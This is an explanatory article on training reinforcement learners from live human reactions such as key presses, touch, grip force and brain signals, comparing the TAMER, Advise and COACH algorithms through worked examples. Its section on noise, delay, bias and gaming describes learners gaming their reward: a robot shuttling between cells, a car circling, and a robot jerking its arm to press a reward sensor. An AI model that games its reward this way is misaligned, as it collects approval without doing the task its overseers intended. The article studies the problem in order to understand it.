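# Human reactions as a real-time reward in reinforcement learning: how the signals are used, and the problems of noise, delay, bias and gaming

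## Turning a person's reaction into a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards. Usually a program computes the reward from the task, such as from the points in a game or the distance a robot has walked; this is an environment reward. The reward can also come from a person, called a trainer, who watches the system and reacts to it. The trainer may press a key, squeeze a handle, smile, frown, or have a brain response that electrodes on the scalp pick up. A reaction signal is any momentary response from the trainer that a device measures and turns into a number for training. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, called this way of teaching "interactive shaping" and treated each reaction the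 learner receives as a number with a time stamp.

Human reactions are attractive as a reward because the trainer doesn't need to program or define success exactly. Writing a reward rule by hand is hard, and learning systems exploit the gaps in it. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) gives the example of a cleaning robot that dirties a room again to earn more reward for cleaning it. A person in the room would see this and stop approving. But a squeeze or a smile can have many causes, and the learning algorithm receives only a number calculated from a sensor reading.

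### The learning problem in a two-cell corridor

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of two cells, with a wall to the left of cell 1 and a charging dock to the right of cell 2. The robot can step left or right, and if it steps into the wall, it stays where it is. The state is the cell the robot is in, the action is the step it takes, and the policy is the rule it uses to choose its steps. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. All other steps earn 0.

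The robot's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the dock has a return of 1 from cell 2 and of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from cell 1. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state under the current policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the robot first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the robot's average behaviour in the same state.

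Suppose the robot has learned nothing yet and chooses left or right with equal chance. Cell 2 then has a value of about 0.79 and cell 1 of about 0.65. Stepping right from cell 2 has an action value of 1, so its advantage is about +0.21; stepping left has an advantage of about −0.21. After training, the robot always steps right and cell 2 has a value of 1. The advantage of stepping right from there falls to 0, solely because the policy has changed. Some trainers' reactions change in a similar way. They warmly praise a beginner's first correct move and give none for the hundredth. The algorithms in the next section differ in whether they allow for this.

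The discount factor γ applies per step, so the weight given to later human reactions depends on how long each step lasts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone looked at a project that used a high value, γ = 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for about 0.134 of an immediate one. At γ = 0, the learner considers only the present step and just has to predict which action will please the trainer now.

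### Signals people give on purpose, and signals they do not

The simplest deliberate signal is a button press. Knox and Stone's trainers had two keys on a keyboard, worth +1 and −1. Each step in their task lasted about 800 milliseconds and trainers could press at any moment, so they could press rapidly to express a stronger opinion. In *Face valuing* (2016), the user had one button, which gave a reward of −5 and sent the learner back to its starting position; not pressing it gave 0. A slider gives a continuous value, and a rating picks one of a few labels. The same device can be used for different kinds of input. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists some button interfaces that let people grade an action the system has taken and others that let them advise it on which action to take. Only the grades are reaction signals as the term is used here.

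Commercial robots have long learned from touch. Owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO trained it through a sensor on its head. In Sony's manual *Communicating for training AIBO*, owners praise the robot by pressing gently while moving their fingers back and forth twice, and scold it with one firm, brief press. In another manual, *Using the head sensor of AIBO*, both presses are gentle, but pressing backwards means praise and pressing forwards means scolding. The newer aibo has a sensor on its back that distinguishes stroking from hitting, according to slides that Sony (2018) presented to robotics developers. In *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses at a Day Service Center*, Wada, Shibata and colleagues (2004) write that stroking also has a positive value for the therapeutic seal robot Paro and beating a negative one, and that over time its behaviour shifts towards what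 its owner likes.

In all these products, the kind of touch determines whether the reward is positive or negative. Argall and Billard (2010), in *A survey of Tactile Human–Robot Interactions*, suggested that the strength of a touch "might correlate to size of reward". They named no system that did this, and a brief search for later studies found none. The force-sensing handle below is therefore a hypothetical example.

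People also touch robots to correct them. In *Policy Adaptation through Tactile Correction*, Argall, Sauser and Billard put touchpads on a robot's arm and hand. The robot paused its task while a teacher slid fingers along the pads to shift the arm into a better position. This kind of correction gives more information than a reward because it marks the movement as wrong and also indicates a better one.

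Involuntary signals are reactions that people don't intend as feedback, such as a facial expression, a change in heart rate or skin conductance, or a brain response. The best-studied brain response for this purpose is the error-related potential (ErrP), which occurs when a person notices an error, whether their own or someone else's. According to Poole and Lee, electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, shows the ErrP as a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. They divide feedback into "explicit" (buttons and simple speech), "implicit" (social cues such as faces and tone of voice) and "intrinsic" (biological signals).

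The line between deliberate and involuntary reactions is not sharp. *Face valuing* asked its user to be as expressive as possible, to give the learner clear cues. An expression made on request is more like a button press than a spontaneous wince, and a system trained on such expressions may do worse with people who watch without trying to be expressive.

### From sensor to number

A trainer could approve by squeezing a handle with a force sensor inside. The system first samples the sensor, which means reading it at a fixed rate. A realistic rate for hand forces is 120 readings a second, which *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023) reports for a study in which 13 pairs of people passed each other a baton full of sensors. If the learner takes one step every 800 milliseconds, each step comes with 96 readings, and the designer has to choose how to combine them into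 one number.

Next come the resting baseline and the scale. Nobody holds a handle with zero force, and a strong hand presses harder than a weak one with the same opinion behind it. Suppose this trainer's resting grip is 2 newtons and the maximum is 12 newtons. A press of 7 newtons then gives

h = (7 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.5

For somebody with a resting grip of 3 newtons and a maximum of 30, the same 7 newtons would give a reward of about 0.15. If grip force weren't scaled to each person, a learner with several trainers would mostly follow the one with the strongest grip.

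How the 96 readings are condensed matters as much. If the trainer holds 7 newtons for only 200 of the 800 milliseconds and then returns to the resting force, the peak gives a reward of 0.5, but the average force is 3.25 newtons and gives 0.125. The peak reflects only how strong the reaction is, while the average also reflects how long it lasts.

A linear function is enough to convert the force on the handle, in newtons, into a reward. Faces and brain signals need a decoder, a trained classifier or regression that estimates the trainer's judgement from the raw measurements. In the usual EEG process, as Poole and Lee describe it, the equipment records the signal, software filters it and extracts the relevant features, and a classifier assigns it to a category such as "error" or "no error". The designer then needs a rule to turn the category into a number. If the decoder returns an 80 per cent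 probability of an error, for example, the designer might set the reward to −0.8. But that number measures the decoder's confidence, not the severity of the error, so the learner would receive a larger penalty for a slight mistake detected with high confidence than for a disastrous one detected with low confidence.

The last step is clipping, which replaces any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. If the range is 0 to 1, a startled squeeze of 14 newtons that would give 1.2 counts as 1, and a slack grip of 1 newton that would give −0.1 counts as 0. Clipping prevents one extreme reading from outweighing a dozen ordinary ones, but it also removes the differences between readings beyond the same limit.

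The result, 0.5, shows that the trainer's hand pressed halfway between rest and maximum, but not why. The trainer may approve, may have tensed up in alarm as the robot swung towards a shelf, or may be shifting grip because the hand is tired. Trainers also have to be taught that a firmer press means approval, since AIBO's owners learned to press firmly when they disapproved. *Spatiotemporal modeling of grip forces captures proficiency in manual robot control* (2023) describes differences in grip force between people of different proficiency at the same task, and notes that clinicians study grip force as a marker in depression, Parkinson's disease and ageing. A trainer who gets better at handling the device could therefore change the reward without changing any opinion. Because the range starts at 0, the trainer cannot use the handle to express disapproval, and an idle hand may mean "wrong",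 "no opinion" or "not looking".

### Where the number enters training

A designer can use the number h at several points in the learning algorithm. Poole and Lee give formulas for most of them, where β is a weight the designer picks.

| Entry point | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| The whole reward | r′ = h |
| An addition to the environment reward | r′ = r + βh |
| Data for a reward model | fit a function ĥ(s, a) to the reactions, then use ĥ in place of h |
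| A change to the action values | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βh(s, a) |
| A change to the policy | choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βh(s, a), or follow the trainer's preferred action with probability β |

A reward model is trained to predict how a person would react to an action in a given state. The trainer then doesn't have to react to every step, and the predictions can be used in any of the other four places. TAMER and COACH are the two best-known algorithms in the field. TAMER learns a reward model and picks the action with the highest predicted reaction, while COACH uses each reaction directly to adjust the policy.

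In the corridor example, the weight β determines whether a trainer's mistake changes the robot's choice. For the trained robot in cell 2, stepping right is worth 1 and stepping left 0.81. Suppose the trainer squeezes at the wrong moment and a press of 0.5 is credited to the step left. If the robot adds βh when it chooses, left now scores 0.81 + 0.5β, and the robot turns away from the dock once β exceeds 0.38. Below that weight the robot still steps right and the mistake does no harm, but the same press would also have no effect if the trainer had a good reason to call the robot back.

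Biasing the learner's choice in a state affects only that state, and the effect disappears when the designer removes the bias. A change to the reward also affects the values of all the states that lead up to it, so it can alter which policy is best as well as how fast the learner finds it. A known exception is an extra reward equal to the discounted difference in a fixed score attached to each state. This leaves the best policy unchanged, because the learner loses by moving away from a favoured state whatever it gained by moving towards it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this guarantee is for a score that does not change over time. He also distinguishes adding to the reward from replacing it outright and from giving guidance alongside it. A trainer's squeezes have no such guarantee, because people do not usually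 take back praise when the robot retraces its steps, and their standards change.

Training on live reactions differs from training on comparisons that people make afterwards, the method behind the human feedback in ChatGPT. For comparisons, the system produces two finished outputs, such as two answers or two short clips of a robot, and a person says which is better, but not by how much. A model then works out a numerical score that fits many such choices. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method halfway between the two, in which people judged video segments one at a time as good or bad. Comparisons and ratings are slower than live reactions, but they make clear which output the person is judging, however long the person thinks about it, while a live reaction could be to any of the last few actions.

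### Noise, delay, bias and gaming

Noise is random variation in the number around the trainer's actual judgement, with no bias in either direction. For example, the trainer means 0.5 each time, but the handle gives 0.4, then 0.65, then 0.45. A decoder that mistakes one expression for another adds larger errors, because it can record approval as disapproval. Averaging over many reactions reduces noise, so the main effect of noise is that the trainer has to spend more time giving reactions.

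Delay is the gap between an action and the reaction to it. With steps of 800 milliseconds, a squeeze one second after a wrong turn arrives during the following step, and a naive learner attributes it to the wrong action. Deciding which earlier actions a reaction refers to is the problem of credit assignment. More data does not solve this by itself. If every reaction comes one step late, a thousand reactions will reinforce the wrong association more strongly than ten.

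Bias is error in one direction that remains after averaging. The most common bias is towards praise. Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained a program to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and found that 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total. Sensors have biases too. If the trainer's resting grip rises from 2 to 3 newtons during a session, the robot receives a reward of 0.1 at every step even when the trainer isn't reacting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an endless run of these rewards adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. This equals the reward for reaching the dock, so the robot can earn that much without ever getting there.

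Gaming occurs when the policy raises the measured signal without doing what the signal was meant to stand for. This can happen even with a simple learner and a trainer who makes no mistakes. Suppose the trainer's squeezes are the only reward in the corridor, and the trainer sensibly gives 0.5 for each step from cell 1 to cell 2, 1 for reaching the dock, and nothing for a step back. From cell 1, walking straight to the dock returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Shuttling between the two cells forever returns 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + …, or about 2.6, so a robot that maximises its return will shuttle rather than go to the dock.

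Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem and found it in real feedback. They took models of 19 trainers' reactions in the car task and had a learner maximise the reward each model predicted, without discounting future reward. All 19 led to the worst possible performance, and in the five cases they inspected by eye, the car was going round in circles. The trainers had taught a learner that maximised only immediate reward, and might have reacted differently to one that also counted future reward. Still, the result shows that a learner can easily end up collecting approval instead of doing the task.

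A robot can also game the reward through the sensor. Argall and Billard warned that the more sensitive a touch sensor is, the more likely it is to register the robot's own movement. If the handle is on the robot's arm, a jerk of the arm presses the handle against the trainer's palm, which raises the reading and rewards the robot for jerking.

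## Three ways to read human feedback

Suppose the robot is in cell 2 of the corridor, next to the dock, and its trainer has a slider that runs from −1 to 1. The first three times the robot steps right, the trainer gives 1. The trainer then comes to expect the step, gives only 0.2 for the next two, and after that gives no feedback. The step is still just as good, so the robot should keep taking it. Whether it does depends on how its learning algorithm interprets the trainer's reactions.

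TAMER treats a reaction as a judgement that the learner can predict. Another algorithm, Advise, treats it as sometimes mistaken evidence about which action is right. COACH treats it as a comparison between the action and what the learner usually does. The table shows what each algorithm computes from the same reactions. In the illustrative settings used here, TAMER moves its prediction halfway towards each new reaction, Advise assumes the trainer is right 80 per cent of the time, and COACH starts with an equal chance of stepping left or right and has a learning rate of 1.

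| Reaction to stepping right | TAMER: predicted reaction | Advise: probability that right is correct | COACH: probability of stepping right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.996 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.999 | 0.78 |
| none | 0.37 | 0.999 | 0.78 |

All five reactions were positive, yet TAMER's number fell after the fourth and fifth.

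### TAMER: a judgement to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, which stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. They assumed that the trainer's reactions follow some function H(s, a), which gives the reaction to action a in state s. The learner builds an estimate of this function, Ĥ(s, a), by going through the same loop at every time step:

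1. Read the trainer's signal since the last step as a number, h.
2. If h is not zero, compute the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the state and action of the last step.
3. Correct the model by a fraction α of the error: Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)].
4. Observe the new state, predict the reaction to each available action, and take the action with the highest prediction.
5. Wait for the next step and start again.

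When steps come too fast for a person to react to each one, TAMER spreads the reaction over several recent steps. In Knox and Stone's experiments, the model was a weighted sum of features of the situation, so a correction in one state also changed the predictions for similar states.

The loop skips the correction when h is zero because the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have left, satisfied with the result. If zeros counted, three silent steps would pull a prediction of 0.875 down to 0.11, and a well-trained robot would start to lose its training as soon as the trainer left. But skipping zeros also means that a trainer who withholds praise on purpose has no effect.

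TAMER also ignores future reactions, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to look ahead because an environment reward usually covers only what has just happened, but a person watching the robot can look ahead before reacting. According to the project's page at UT Austin, the intuition behind TAMER is that a trainer's feedback can be a complete judgement on the long-term desirability of recent behaviour. If that is true, adding up future reactions is unnecessary, and it can do harm. Adding them up made the robot in the last section shuttle between its two cells forever. With the same trainer, TAMER would compare 0.5 for stepping right with 0 for stepping left in cell 1, and 1 with 0 in cell 2, so it would step right both times and reach the dock.

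Knox and Stone point out that the predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions in each state as the trainer would. They also found that always taking the top-ranked action gave enough exploration for their tasks. If that action is wrong, the trainer punishes it until its prediction drops below that of another action, which the learner then tries. The trainer must be able to punish, so the force-sensing handle from the last section, which only registers approval, would be a poor fit. This way of exploring also fails for any good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

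TAMER's weakness is that it assumes trainers use a fixed scale. After three reactions of 1, the model in the table predicts 0.875. A reaction of 0.2 then gives an error of 0.2 − 0.875 = −0.675, and the prediction falls to about 0.54. The trainer meant "still good", but the correction is the same as for a mild reprimand. This alone does no harm, because the prediction for stepping left is 0. But suppose a mistimed reaction of 1 had earlier been credited to the step left, raising its prediction to 0.5. A second reaction of 0.2 then lowers the prediction for stepping right to 0.37, and the faint praise makes the robot turn away from the dock. The trainer can repair this by punishing the step left, but first has to notice what went wrong.

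Knox and Stone had anticipated part of this problem. They called the trainer's function "a moving target" and expected people to raise their standards as the learner improved, though they had not tested this. They therefore used models that keep updating. The updates let TAMER follow a trainer who changes their mind about an action, but they also cause faint praise to lower the prediction.

### Advise: evidence about which action is right

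Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), removed the scale altogether. Their algorithm, Advise, accepts only the labels "right" and "wrong" and assumes that the trainer knows the right action, but that the label reaching the learner is correct only with probability C, the trainer's consistency. For each action in each state, the learner keeps a count Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

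P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For C = 0.8 and a count of 2, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. It is Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. If the action is right, a trainer who is correct 80 per cent of the time gives two "right" labels with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the action is wrong, the probability of the same two labels is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The action is therefore 16 times as likely to be right as wrong. Five "right" labels and three "wrong" ones give the same result as two "right" labels alone, because each "wrong" label cancels a "right" one.

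Griffith and colleagues mostly used a version that assumes each state has only one right action. In this version, labels on the other actions also count, and the probability of action a is proportional to C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^(sum of the other actions' counts). If the robot has two net "right" labels for stepping right and one net "wrong" label for stepping left, the odds for stepping right rise from 16:1 to 64:1.

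Advise works alongside a learner that has its own environment reward and its own estimate of how likely each action is to be best. It multiplies the learner's probabilities by those from the trainer's feedback, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the robot's own experience gives stepping right a 30 per cent chance of being best. With a count of 2 from the trainer, the combined chance is 0.3 × 16 / (0.3 × 16 + 0.7), or about 87 per cent. The trainer's influence grows with the evidence, and nobody has to choose the weight β that the designs in the last section needed.

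In a review that NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer objected that counting labels amounts to turning them into values. This is partly right. The logarithm of the odds is Δ × log(C / (1 − C)), so every label adds a fixed amount to a score, as a reward would. But the trainer's reliability determines that amount, and the score applies only to the labelled action. It does not add to the value of earlier states, so the robot cannot build up a return by collecting labels in a loop.

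Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer that used a hand-made list of the best action in every state. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is a learner with no trainer and 1 is the highest possible total reward. When the trainer labelled every step correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. The best rival method, which added a tuned multiple of the feedback to the action values, scored 0.58 and 0.16. Advise came first in six of the eight combinations of game and trainer quality. It clearly lost one of the other two, scoring 0.13 to that rival's 0.25 in Pac-Man when the trainer labelled half the steps and got 80 per cent of those labels right. In a larger Frogger grid with more than 33,000 states, Advise still helped, while the rival methods had almost no effect at their earlier settings.

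Advise has one setting that can be wrong, its estimate of C. When the estimate was set to 0.55 but the true value was 0.8, Advise learned hardly faster than with no trainer, because a count of 2 then gave an action only a 60 per cent chance of being right. Setting the estimate to 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when labels are rare.

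Unlike the simulated trainer's mistakes, people's mistakes often aren't independent of each other. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, note that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. Advise cannot account for this. At C = 0.8, ten "right" labels put the odds that the action is right at about a million to one, even if all ten come from the same misunderstanding.

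They nevertheless got good results with 26 volunteers and an assumed C of 0.7. The volunteers judged recorded Pac-Man games, and a learner then played 1,000 games using their labels. On one board it averaged 462 points, against 444 with a simulated trainer and 426 with none; on another board the figures were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated trainer was based on a single winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, whereas the volunteers accepted any sensible way to win. The volunteers were silent about 30 per cent of the time, and the learner did better when it counted silence as "right", even for volunteers who had been told that silence would mean "wrong". But the recorded moves were better than random ones, so in this experiment labelling every move "right" also helped.

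Fading praise is not a problem for Advise. A reaction of 0.2 counts as one more "right" label, and silence doesn't change the count. Even with the mistimed reaction from the TAMER example, the robot would have five labels for stepping right and one for stepping left, which still gives odds of 256 to 1 in favor of stepping right. Advise has trouble when a trainer praises an action at first and later punishes it because the learner should now know better. It treats the change as noise from an unreliable trainer, and it needs five "wrong" labels to cancel five early "right" ones. Cederborg and colleagues could not observe this because their volunteers watched recordings, so no learner was improving in response to the labels.

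### COACH: a comparison with current behaviour

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people change their rating of the same action. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by a needlessly long detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest clean route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward). Each participant watched three walks. The first two differed between groups, but in the third the dog always took the "alright" route.

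MacGlashan and colleagues compared the reactions to the first step of the third walk, which was identical for everyone. People who had seen a bad dog gave it an average of +9.8, with a median of 24. Those who had seen an alright dog gave −18.3, with a median of −23.5, and those who had seen a good dog gave −10.8, with a median of −18. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Tiredness could explain that decline, but not why the same step earned praise from one group and punishment from the other two. Feedback of this kind is policy-dependent, meaning that it changes with the learner's current level of skill.

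They modelled it with the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's average behaviour. As the robot in the corridor improves, the advantage of stepping right from cell 2 shrinks to about 0.02 when the robot steps right nine times out of ten, and to 0 when it always does. Praise that follows the advantage therefore fades by itself.

MacGlashan and colleagues show in an earlier version of the paper that an action's advantage can also change sign as the learner improves. Suppose that in some state walking through the green is worth 0.2, the detour 0.6 and the best route 0.8. The detour then has an advantage of +0.4 for a dog that nearly always walks through the green, but −0.2 for one that nearly always takes the best route. Professional animal trainers deliberately use this effect by rewarding a rough approximation of the behaviour they want until the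 animal can do better.

The update rule of COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) comes from the policy gradient, a standard result about how to improve a policy whose behaviour depends on adjustable parameters θ. Let π(s, a) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and let ρ be its expected return. The direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises fastest is

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

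Here d(s) reflects how often the policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely. Updating θ with this formula raises the probability of actions in proportion to their value.

A learner cannot compute the whole sum, but it samples the terms as it acts. It visits states according to d(s) and takes each action with probability π(s, a). Common actions therefore turn up more often than the formula requires, and dividing by π(s, a) corrects for that. If f is a number whose average is Q(s, a), the learner can make this change after each step, with learning rate α:

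Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Subtracting from f any v(s) that is the same for every action in a state makes no difference on average. The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 and v(s) cancels out. If v(s) is the value V(s), the subtraction leaves the advantage. COACH uses the trainer's reaction as f.

In cell 2 the policy can have a single parameter θ, with the probability of stepping right equal to 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The fraction in the update then equals one minus that probability. The first reaction of 1 changes θ from 0 to 0.5 and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.62. The fourth reaction, 0.2, raises it from 0.76 to 0.77. Faint praise therefore still raises the probability slightly, while silence leaves it unchanged. The probability is only 0.78 when the trainer in the table goes quiet, so the robot will sometimes step left, and the trainer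 will have to react to those mistakes to finish the training.

MacGlashan and colleagues claim that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the trainer's reactions average Q(s, a) − v(s) under the learner's current policy. The claim still holds if the trainer is too generous by the same amount for every action in a state. But the differences between the reactions to those actions have to match the differences in the actions' long-term value, which depend on what the learner will do next. MacGlashan and colleagues admit that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know this, and in practice can only estimate it by watching.

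The dog experiment doesn't show that people meet the condition, because it measured reactions to one action under three policies and the condition is about several actions under one policy. The results also don't fit the pure advantage very well. A step that an alright dog always takes has an advantage of 0, but people who had seen such a dog gave the step −18.3 on average. They seem to have compared the dog with the best route as well as with its own past.

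### COACH against TAMER in simulation and on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues next compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises future reward. The learner had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to reach a goal worth 5 points, and lost a point each time it entered a cell on the direct path. They gave each algorithm three kinds of simulated feedback and ran each combination 99 times.

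When the feedback was just these points, Q-learning did best. TAMER could fail to learn, since most steps earned nothing and it does not look ahead. COACH also did poorly until it was changed so that each reaction affected earlier steps. When the feedback also gave a point for every correct action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, while Q-learning learned to avoid ending the attempt because continuing earned more points. When the feedback was the advantage under the learner's current policy, COACH did best. Q-learning still performed badly after 100 attempts in 14 per cent of runs, and TAMER never reached the goal within the limit of 1,000 steps in 29 per cent of runs.

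So each algorithm did best on the feedback it was designed for. The comparison shows that a wrong assumption about feedback can hurt performance, but it doesn't show which assumption fits the feedback people give. The comparison also used a simplified TAMER that added α × f to its estimate instead of correcting a prediction error. With that rule, faint praise can never lower an estimate, so the failures in the grid must have a different cause from the one in the table above.

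The original kind of failure did appear on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The trainer, who had co-written the paper, used a game controller to give rewards of +1, +4 or −1, while the robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds. People cannot react that quickly, so COACH applied each reward to the action taken 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. The weight halved about every half-second for +1 or −1, but took almost four minutes to halve for +4, so the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions at once.

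COACH learned all five behaviours that the author tried to teach, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones: following a ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when far away but backing off when near. It failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one, the robot had to drive back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach with +4. TAMER had no way to credit such a long sequence, so this failure has more to do with delay than with the meaning of feedback.

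To isolate the effect of faint praise, MacGlashan and colleagues trained TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove forward. That single reward was far below what TAMER had predicted, so its predicted reward for staying still fell below its predicted reward for driving forward. This test shows the mechanism clearly, but the robot trials as a whole are weaker evidence for COACH, because the only trainer knew how the algorithm worked and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved.

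### Choices in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews tend to favour reading human feedback as an advantage. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, calls this the more accurate account of feedback that changes during learning. Bahrpeyma likewise considers reactions that depend on the learner's competence closer to an advantage than to a reward. He classes TAMER as a method that replaces the reward, and Advise and COACH as methods that guide the policy without changing the reward.

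New algorithms have mostly kept the older designs and fixed their weaknesses. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to several trainers and estimates each trainer's consistency, C, during learning, so nobody has to supply it in advance. To save the trainers' time, the method requests feedback only on the actions with the greatest uncertainty. It learned faster in most tests, including one on simulated blood glucose control in diabetes, but all the feedback was simulated. The method still assigns each trainer a single level of consistency, so it would probably rate a person who raises their standards halfway through as unreliable.

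Another solution is to ask people how to improve an action instead of asking them to grade it. *CueLearner* (2025) notes that TAMER and other methods that learn a reward from people can need many human judgements. It has trainers indicate a better action relative to what the robot just did. This avoids the question of what a grade of 0.2 means, but the trainer has to know what a better action would look like.

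In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) still predict people's live grades, but drop the fixed scale. They used recordings of 50 people who each graded a learner in three visual games, for five minutes in one and ten minutes in each of the other two. The same person often gave similar behaviour very different grades. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising standards: people reward a learner for exploring early on, but later expect it to head for the goal. Their plots clearly show the inconsistency in two of the three games, but do not distinguish changing standards from ordinary noise.

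Their method assumes that a person's grading standard holds steady for about five seconds. It compares the ten grades given in that time in pairs and trains a reward model to predict which of two pieces of behaviour got the higher grade. Grades that differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range count as a tie. The method never directly compares a 1 from the first minute with a 0.2 from the ninth, so faint praise late in training does not count against the praised action. With good trainers, learning from these comparisons worked better than predicting the grades themselves. When Ji and Chen combined the reward models of all 50 people by vote, the learner did better in the harder games than one trained on an expert-designed reward.

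## What delay and measurement error do to learning

TAMER, Advise and COACH all rely on matching each reaction to the right action and correctly identifying it as praise or criticism. A late button press can link the reaction to the wrong action, and a misread sensor can cause praise to be recorded as criticism, or the reverse. How much this harms learning depends on the kind of error.

### Spreading a late reaction over past steps

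Knox and Stone concluded from their work on TAMER that trainers can label individual actions when these are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. In their Mountain Car task, where a simulated car has to get up a hill, the car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken several more actions before a trainer could press a key.

TAMER deals with this through a probability density f(x), which describes how likely a reaction is to come x seconds after the action it refers to. Knox and Stone always set the density to 0 for the first 0.2 seconds, because they assumed that people cannot respond faster. If a step began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₀ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

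c = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₀ to t₁

This is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step, and the shares of all steps add up to 1.

For Mountain Car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, so the density is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 per second in that window. Suppose a press arrives just as a step ends. That step began 0.15 seconds earlier, too recently for the trainer to have reacted to it, so it gets no credit. The step before it overlaps the window for 0.1 seconds and gets 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The two before that lie entirely inside the window and each get 2.5 × 0.15 = 0.375. The table compares these shares with three simpler rules.

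| When the step took place | Latest step only | TAMER | Trace that halves each step | Same trace, starting one step earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.15 s ago | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s ago | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30–0.45 s ago | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.45–0.60 s ago | 0 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Earlier | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

TAMER compares the press with the weighted sum of its predictions for these steps, then corrects each prediction in proportion to its weight. If each step has its own prediction, starting at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5, a press of +1 raises the three predictions by 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875.

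Giving all the credit to the latest step goes wrong whenever the car changes direction. Suppose the car accelerates left for three steps and then right for one, and the trainer's praise for going left arrives at the end of the fourth step. The simple rule gives all the credit to accelerating right, while TAMER gives it all to accelerating left. If the car picked its actions at random, the latest action would be unrelated to the one the trainer was reacting to, and the car would learn nothing under the simple rule from any number of presses. If the car always switches at the same point, the simple rule credits the wrong action every time.

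When the assumed density is right, TAMER's weighting does not bias learning, because the average reaction equals the weighted sum that the model predicts, but it does increase the amount of data needed. For a car that picks good and bad actions at random, TAMER needs at least 1 / (0.25² + 0.375² + 0.375²), or about three, times as many presses as a learner given the exact step the trainer meant. A slower signal, such as the change in blood oxygen that follows brain activity, requires even more data. If its delay were uncertain by 4 seconds instead of 0.4, TAMER would spread the credit over about 27 steps, with less than 4 per cent for each.

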